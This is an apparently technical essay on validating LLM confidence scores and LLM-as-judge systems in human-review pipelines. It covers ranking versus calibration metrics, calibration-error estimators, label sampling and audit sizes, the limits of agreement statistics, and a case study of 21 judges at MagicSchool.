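A score may predict mistakes only because it tracks how hard the question is, which a method that needs much less compute might also do. Pishehvar and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on artificial arithmetic problems, where its AUROC for spotting the small model's mistakes was 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A simple rule based on the number of digits and operations in the question reached 0.839 and 0.830 without calling a model. The ten samples per question therefore added nothing useful. Even a perfect router would have been only 2.1 points more accurate on these problems than always using the large model.

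On GSM8K, semantic entropy scored 0.871, far better than the 0.649 for a difficulty measure that counted the calculation steps in the official solution. A router wouldn't have that solution, so the comparison unfairly favored the difficulty measure.

The record of past results did much worse on this check. On the artificial problems, it predicted whether the large model would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.908. But artificial problems that looked alike were also about equally hard, so the program could predict a problem's difficulty almost perfectly from similar ones (a rank correlation of 0.98). Pishehvar and colleagues therefore expected the method to fail on GSM8K, where wording is a much weaker guide to difficulty. The rank correlation there was 0.23, and the AUROC fell to 0.518, barely better than guessing. They tested only 100 questions and give no confidence interval, but a drop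 that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Savings in human review

When a program escalates outputs to people, a review usually costs far more than ten calls to a small model, so the cost of sampling matters less than the errors in the accepted outputs.

In this example with invented figures, a team has 10,000 outputs and wants at most 3% of the accepted ones to be wrong. According to the scores, it can accept 7,000 outputs at 97% accuracy and review the other 3,000. An audit then finds that only 90% of the accepted outputs are correct, perhaps because a filter changed which outputs reached the scoring step. The team has therefore accepted 700 wrong outputs instead of the expected 210. The audit also shows that, to stay within the 3% limit, the team can accept only the 4,000 highest-scoring outputs.

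The table assumes that a review costs $2, that each error that passes costs $20, and that reviewers catch every error they see.

| | Claimed | Found by the audit | With a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews avoided | 7,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Accuracy of accepted outputs | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| Errors passed | 210 | 700 | 120 |
| Review costs avoided | $14,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of errors | $4,200 | $14,000 | $2,400 |
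| Net saving | $9,800 | $0 | $5,600 |

At the original threshold, the errors cost as much as the avoided reviews save. Raising the threshold increases the number of reviews from 3,000 to 6,000. The extra reviews cost $6,000 but prevent 580 errors that would have cost $11,600, because about one in five of the outputs between the two thresholds is wrong. At these prices, a review is worthwhile whenever an output has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

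Do Rosario and Atef found a similar trade-off when they used Jev alone and accepted only its more confident verdicts. When they accepted every verdict, 84.1% of the claims that Jev labelled supported were supported. This rose to 88.1% when they accepted the most confident 69% of verdicts, and to 97.1% when they accepted the most confident 35%. A team with a 3% limit on unsupported claims among those it passes could therefore have used Jev for only about a third of its work. This share may be optimistic, because they accepted only 174 verdicts at that threshold and compared the thresholds on the same data.

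## Validating ranking and calibration separately in an oversight pipeline

A team can check its scores by labelling a sample of outputs and comparing the labels with the scores. The right metric for this comparison depends on the decision the scores will guide.

| Decision | What the score has to get right | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Which 500 outputs a fixed team reviews | The order of the outputs most likely to be wrong | Share of all errors that are among those 500 |
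| Which outputs to accept without review | Accuracy near and above the threshold | Error rate in a random sample of accepted outputs |
| What accuracy to report | The average over all outputs | Accuracy of a random sample of all outputs, with or without a correction based on the judge |

A score can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compares models for an assistant that follows a conversation and occasionally offers a hint. At each pause, a small model called a gate scores whether the user needs one. These scores concern timing, not correctness, but the same measures apply. The test data had 28,058 pauses, and the user needed a hint at 12% of them.

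| | Gate with the best ranking (RoBERTa-large) | Gate with the best calibration (Gemma-3-1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.890 | 0.842 |
| ECE | 0.304 | 0.043 |
| Threshold | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Hints offered | about 3,550 | about 3,490 |
| Share of needed hints offered | 84% | 77% |

The first row measures ranking. It is the share of chosen pauses that called for a hint, averaged as the threshold falls and the gate finds more of the pauses that need one. Random scores would get about 0.12. The last two rows are derived from the false-alarm rates and F1 scores in the paper. The RoBERTa gate found more of the right moments with nearly the same number of hints, although its scores were off by 30 points on average. It is the better choice for picking moments, but a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that a hint is needed.

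Two scores with similar calibration can also differ in how informative they are about individual outputs. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), one method had an ECE of 0.07, among the lowest in the comparison. Its resolution (how far accuracy differs between high and low scores) was 0.029, compared with 0.064 for a less well calibrated method.

Good ranking and good calibration often go together. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared many confidence measures on short answers, and two of the top four for ranking were also among the top four for calibration.

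### Testing the ranking

AUROC counts every pair of a correct and a wrong output equally, but a team that can review only a fixed number of outputs benefits only if the errors are among those it reviews. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the team can review the 100 with the lowest scores. If 100 correct outputs have the lowest scores, followed by all 100 wrong ones, AUROC is 0.89 and the team finds no errors. If half the wrong outputs are at the very bottom and the other half at the very top, AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, but the team finds 50 errors.

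The share of errors caught within the budget measures this directly. It should be compared with the share that random review would catch and the most that any score could catch. In the running example, 400 of model A's 1,000 outputs are wrong. The judge rejects 270 outputs, and 240 of these are wrong.

| Outputs reviewed | Errors caught at random | Errors caught with the judge | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
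| 100 | 10% | 22% | 25% |
| 400 | 40% | 67% | 100% |

The judge is nearly perfect for a team that can review 100 outputs but mediocre for one that can review 400, because 160 of the 730 outputs it passes are wrong.

If the budget isn't fixed yet, a curve of error against coverage is more useful. The team plots the error rate among the accepted outputs as it lowers the threshold. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average error rate across coverage levels, as in the QueryProof test, so lower is better. AURC also depends on the model's overall error rate. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect ranking gives an AURC of about 0.005 and a random one about 0.10. For a model that is wrong half the time, these values are about 0.15 and 0.50. To compare scores from different models, the team therefore needs to subtract each model's perfect value first.

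Recalibration usually improves this curve only slightly. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), isotonic calibration cut the ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 but lowered AURC only from 0.079 to 0.076. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found the same with temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one factor. Averaging five separately fine-tuned copies of the model improved both calibration and ranking, but takes five times as much compute to run.

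A good ranking may also come from question difficulty alone, as it did on the artificial arithmetic problems. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% correct answers, and half are hard, with 50%. A score that only reflects whether a question is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.74, which is within the usual range for confidence signals on factual questions, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same difficulty. A team can check for this by computing AUROC separately within groups of similar questions, or by testing a simple baseline on the same data. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested such a baseline on 200 cases. Through the paper's scoring pipeline, GPT-5.5 reached an AUROC of 0.783, and a baseline that only counted words reached 0.831. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the language model may not have been worse, but there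 is no sign that it helped. GPT-5.5 scored 0.851 when used directly, without the pipeline.

A score that tracks difficulty becomes less useful once an earlier step has sorted the outputs by difficulty. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) studied cascades in which each model's score had an AUROC of 0.8 over all queries. When the scores depended heavily on difficulty shared across the models, the second model's score had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.78 on the queries that reached it.

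### Testing calibration

A reliability diagram shows where a score is miscalibrated by plotting the observed accuracy of each group of outputs against the group's mean score. A calibrated score gives points along the diagonal, and points below it mean that the score is too high. For a team that accepts outputs scoring above 0.9, only the points near and above 0.9 matter. The signed gap between mean score and observed accuracy among the accepted outputs gives the size and direction of the error in one number.

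A threshold chosen using labeled cases still needs to be tested on new ones. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) used 200 cases to choose a threshold at which no more than 10% of accepted decisions were wrong. On new cases, the program accepted 67% of decisions, and 14% of those were wrong. A later check found that the new cases were no harder, which suggests that the threshold was fitted too closely to the original 200.

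Calibration can also fail for particular kinds of output. Suppose a model gives 500 geography answers and 500 medical answers a score of 0.8, and 90% of the geography answers are correct but only 70% of the medical ones. Over all 1,000 answers the score is perfectly calibrated, yet the medical answers are wrong three times as often as the geography answers. Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, recommend fitting a separate correction for each group of similar texts for this reason. (Their own tests on summaries used another model's scores as the truth, so they don't show that the corrected scores match human judgment.)

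Checking many groups requires many labels, and some groups will look miscalibrated by chance. If a team checks ten groups with 95% intervals, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will look miscalibrated even when the score is perfectly calibrated in all of them. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, starting with those where errors do the most harm.

### Why calibration error is hard to measure

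ECE tends to be too high in small samples. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and all the outputs have scores near 0.8. With 100 labelled outputs in ten groups of ten, each group's accuracy differs from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average by chance, so the ECE is about 0.10 instead of zero. With 10,000 labelled outputs, it would be about 0.01. Using fewer groups reduces this noise but can hide errors, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.6 and 0.8.

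Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without groups, called rankECE. Sort the n labelled outputs by score, write Sᵢ for the i-th score and Yᵢ for whether that output is correct (1 or 0), and multiply the errors of neighbouring outputs:

rankECE = (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ₊₁)

Two neighbours have nearly the same score, so any error in the score is about the same for both. Their chance errors are independent and cancel on average, so the product of their total errors averages to about the square of the shared error. In the example, accuracy was 80% for scores of about 0.6 and 60% for scores of about 0.8. The products average 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the first group and (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04 in the second, so rankECE is about 0.04, and its square root is the true error of 0.2.

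The expected value of rankECE is never above the true squared calibration error, and with at least four outputs it is zero only if the score is perfectly calibrated. It can be too low if the score's error changes rapidly between neighbouring scores. For most scores, though not all, the difference between the expected value and the true squared calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of outputs.

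rankECE still takes a lot of labels. With 1,000 labelled outputs and calibrated scores near 0.7, it will exceed about 0.011 one time in twenty by chance. That is what one would expect from a score that is off by ten points everywhere, so 1,000 labels are not enough to reliably detect smaller errors.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate calibration error by fitting a correction to the scores on some of the labelled outputs and measuring how much it improves the scores on the rest. If the scores are already calibrated, no correction can improve them. The expected estimate is never above the true error, because an imperfect correction finds only part of it. The estimate is in the same units as ordinary ECE and can be split into the error from scores that are too high and the error from scores that are too low, so a team can see whether it is accepting or reviewing too many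 outputs.

### Which outputs to label

Reviewers mostly see outputs that the judge has flagged, so their findings are not enough to audit it. In the running example, they would label the 270 outputs from model A that the judge rejects and find that 240 are wrong, which shows that 89% of the flags are right. They would not see the 160 wrong outputs that the judge accepts. The judge's specificity is 60%, but it would appear to be 100% in this sample because the judge rejected every output in it.

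The audit therefore has to include accepted outputs. The team can either draw a simple random sample of all outputs or sample accepted and rejected outputs separately and weight the results by group size. If it labels 100 of the 730 accepted outputs and 100 of the 270 rejected ones, it should find about 22 errors in the first sample and 89 in the second. The weighted estimate is 0.73 × 0.22 + 0.27 × 0.89 = 40%, which matches the true error rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 111 errors in 200 labels, or about 56%.

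*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) shows how much the mix of accepted and rejected explanations in a sample can affect measured agreement. The paper used a language model to check whether other judges' explanations supported their verdicts, and a person then checked 120 of the results. The sample deliberately included a high share of explanations that the model had rejected, 78 of the 120. The model agreed with the person on 87% of the rejected explanations and all of the accepted ones, which came to 110 of the 120, or 92%. For any other mix, overall agreement would lie between 87% and 100%.

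In the same check, the person could see the model's verdict before deciding, so the paper treats the κ of 0.83 as an upper bound. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a university blog post, cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Labellers should therefore see neither the score nor the verdict, and should get passed and rejected outputs in a mixed order so that they can't guess the verdict from the order.

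The final test also needs labels that were not used to write the judge's prompt or choose a threshold. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes this separation its own step, before drawing the random sample for human labelling. It matters most when there are few labels. When Talukder and Haque chose each gate's threshold on 26,410 pauses from other conversations instead of on the test data, the F1 score fell by only 0.0016 on average.

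A team has to repeat the audit when part of the system changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that replacing the judge can change a score even if the responses stay the same. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. A vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to do real work to establish that the product was no worse.

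If the judge changes, the team can run the new one on already labelled outputs, because those labels are still valid. The team needs labels for new outputs if the model or a filter changes.

### How many outputs to label

If an audit of n randomly chosen outputs finds no errors, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. No errors in 100 accepted outputs therefore still allows an error rate of about 3%, or 210 errors among 7,000 accepted outputs. To bring the limit down to 1%, the team would have to label about 300 outputs without finding an error.

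Showing that the error rate is below 3% takes 99 labels if they reveal no errors, 157 if they reveal one and 208 if they reveal two. The team has to choose the number of labels in advance, because labeling until the result looks good makes the calculated upper limit on the error rate too low.

A team needs few labels to detect a large gap between the expected and true error rates. In the invented example where the team expected 3% errors and the true rate was 10%, it would find about ten errors in 100 labeled outputs rather than the expected three. If the true rate were 5%, the team would need about 540 labels for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 3%.

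The corrections described earlier can combine human labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate overall accuracy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using a judge if the squared correlation between its verdicts and human labels is below 0.2. Under the limit from Dorner and colleagues, 100 labels combined with such a judge's verdicts are at most as useful as 125 labels alone. The software from *How to Run Statistics* also does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 labels.

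### What agreement with people shows

Many teams validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested this practice with 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people say which chatbot response they prefer, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of human verdicts, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. All 21 judges had a gap of at least 33 points between the two measures.

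Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If two raters agree by chance a third of the time, as the paper assumes, 85% agreement gives a κ of about 0.77. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and κ probably includes them, so much of the gap may come from how the judges handle ties.

On MT-Bench, the judges' κ ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so they looked about equally good. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that wants to know whether a judge can identify correct answers should therefore not rely on a preference benchmark such as MT-Bench.

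Getting the same verdict twice isn't evidence of accuracy either. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pair repeatedly (0.992), but it favoured one position over the other by about 69% to 31%, although every pair appeared in both orders. Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before using a judge:

1. Report κ or a similar measure next to raw agreement.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure the position bias.
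3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.
5. If the judge is highly consistent, confirm that its position bias is low.

None of these checks measures calibration, because most providers in the study don't give access to the probabilities it would require.

High agreement is especially uninformative when errors are rare. In one check in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses, but it had passed all 105, including the three that were inaccurate, so its κ was zero. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found something similar when models checked BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95%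 of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 87% for a single person. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%. Since 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, a program that approved everything would also have agreed with the majority on 94.5% of them.

It helps to count the cases where a judge is too lenient separately from those where it is too harsh. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on meeting summaries with those of two people. In 84 of the 93 cases where the two people agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient. Its pass rate will therefore be too high on most sets of summaries.

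Validation is harder when different people label different items, so that few items have labels from everyone. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a statistical test for this situation. It checks whether agreement within a panel of people falls by more than an acceptable margin when the model replaces some of them. About 100 labelled items are often enough. But the test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the people, and a model can pass it without having calibrated scores. Some fields lack even that many labels. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) developed a method for old programming languages such as COBOL, where experts are scarce. They warn that without validation, one unverified model ends up approving another's work.

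More agreement among the judges doesn't replace these labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the grading instructions without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

The human labels can also be a problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that when several ratings of an item are reasonable, reducing them to one correct label can make a validation misleading. For such items, disagreeing with the label isn't necessarily a mistake.

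A judge can also fail an agreement test and still be useful for a particular decision. *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used judges to find unsupported claims in product descriptions, so that a search system could rank those products lower. None of the judges met the preset standard for agreement with 370 human labels, but the best local judge achieved 79% to 100% of the reduction that perfect labels would have given, with no measured harm to honest descriptions. Xia and colleagues don't consider the system validated, and part of the comparison with human labels still awaits review.

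Many studies don't measure the judge's agreement with experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reviewed 49 studies and found that 13 used no human expert to validate the judge. The median number of experts was three.

### Twenty-one judges at MagicSchool

MagicSchool's experience shows that a team can greatly improve one measure without checking another. The company uses 21 judges to flag problems in its products' responses, such as false claims, excessive praise or text that breaks off. Analysts use these flags to decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

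The judges raised too many false alarms. Over six months they flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second judge model disagreed with 94% of those flags. Rohlfs and colleagues therefore chose the best judge model for each type of failure, rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear failures count, and had most judges evaluate a response up to five times, flagging it only if it failed every time. They tested the revised judges on 2,482 synthetic cases and on 570 synthetic responses that each contained a severe failure.

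| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| Severe failures caught, by the worst of the 21 judges | 73.3% | 100% |

About half of the flags the analysts read are now real failures, which is a large improvement for them. With 88 flags, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 39% to 59%, and precision may be lower on new cases because the team chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases. People checked all 88 of the later flags, but fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier 4,002. This difference might partly explain why the stricter system found more real failures than the old one, although the new judge models may also have caught some that the old ones missed.

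The 100% capture rate for severe failures is based on 12 to 79 cases per judge. The lower limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval is 73.5% for the judge with 12 cases and 95.4% for the one with 79. The team chose its settings using these same cases, so these limits don't apply to new failures of the same kind. The cases were also deliberately unambiguous. Thirteen of the 21 judges had already caught all of theirs before the changes, so the test was unlikely to show any improvement or decline for them.

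Nobody has measured how many ordinary failures the new system misses. The 21 judges gave 52,122 verdicts on the 2,482 cases, and people checked only the flags. Requiring all five runs to fail a response makes misses more likely. If a single run catches a moderate failure 80% of the time and the runs are independent, all five will catch it only 33% of the time. Repeated runs of one judge tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller, but we can't estimate its size from severe cases that every run catches. Rohlfs and colleagues say that they measured recall only for severe failures and that the design wouldn't suit real-time moderation.

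To measure the misses, the team would need to review a random sample of real responses that no judge flagged. If one in 1,000 contains a failure, people would have to read about 3,000 to find three. MagicSchool already records when runs disagree, so the team could find more failures by oversampling those responses and weighting the results. But the system stops at the first run that passes a response, so a failure that gets past the first run never appears among the recorded disagreements. The team would have to complete all the runs on a random sample to find out how often this happens.
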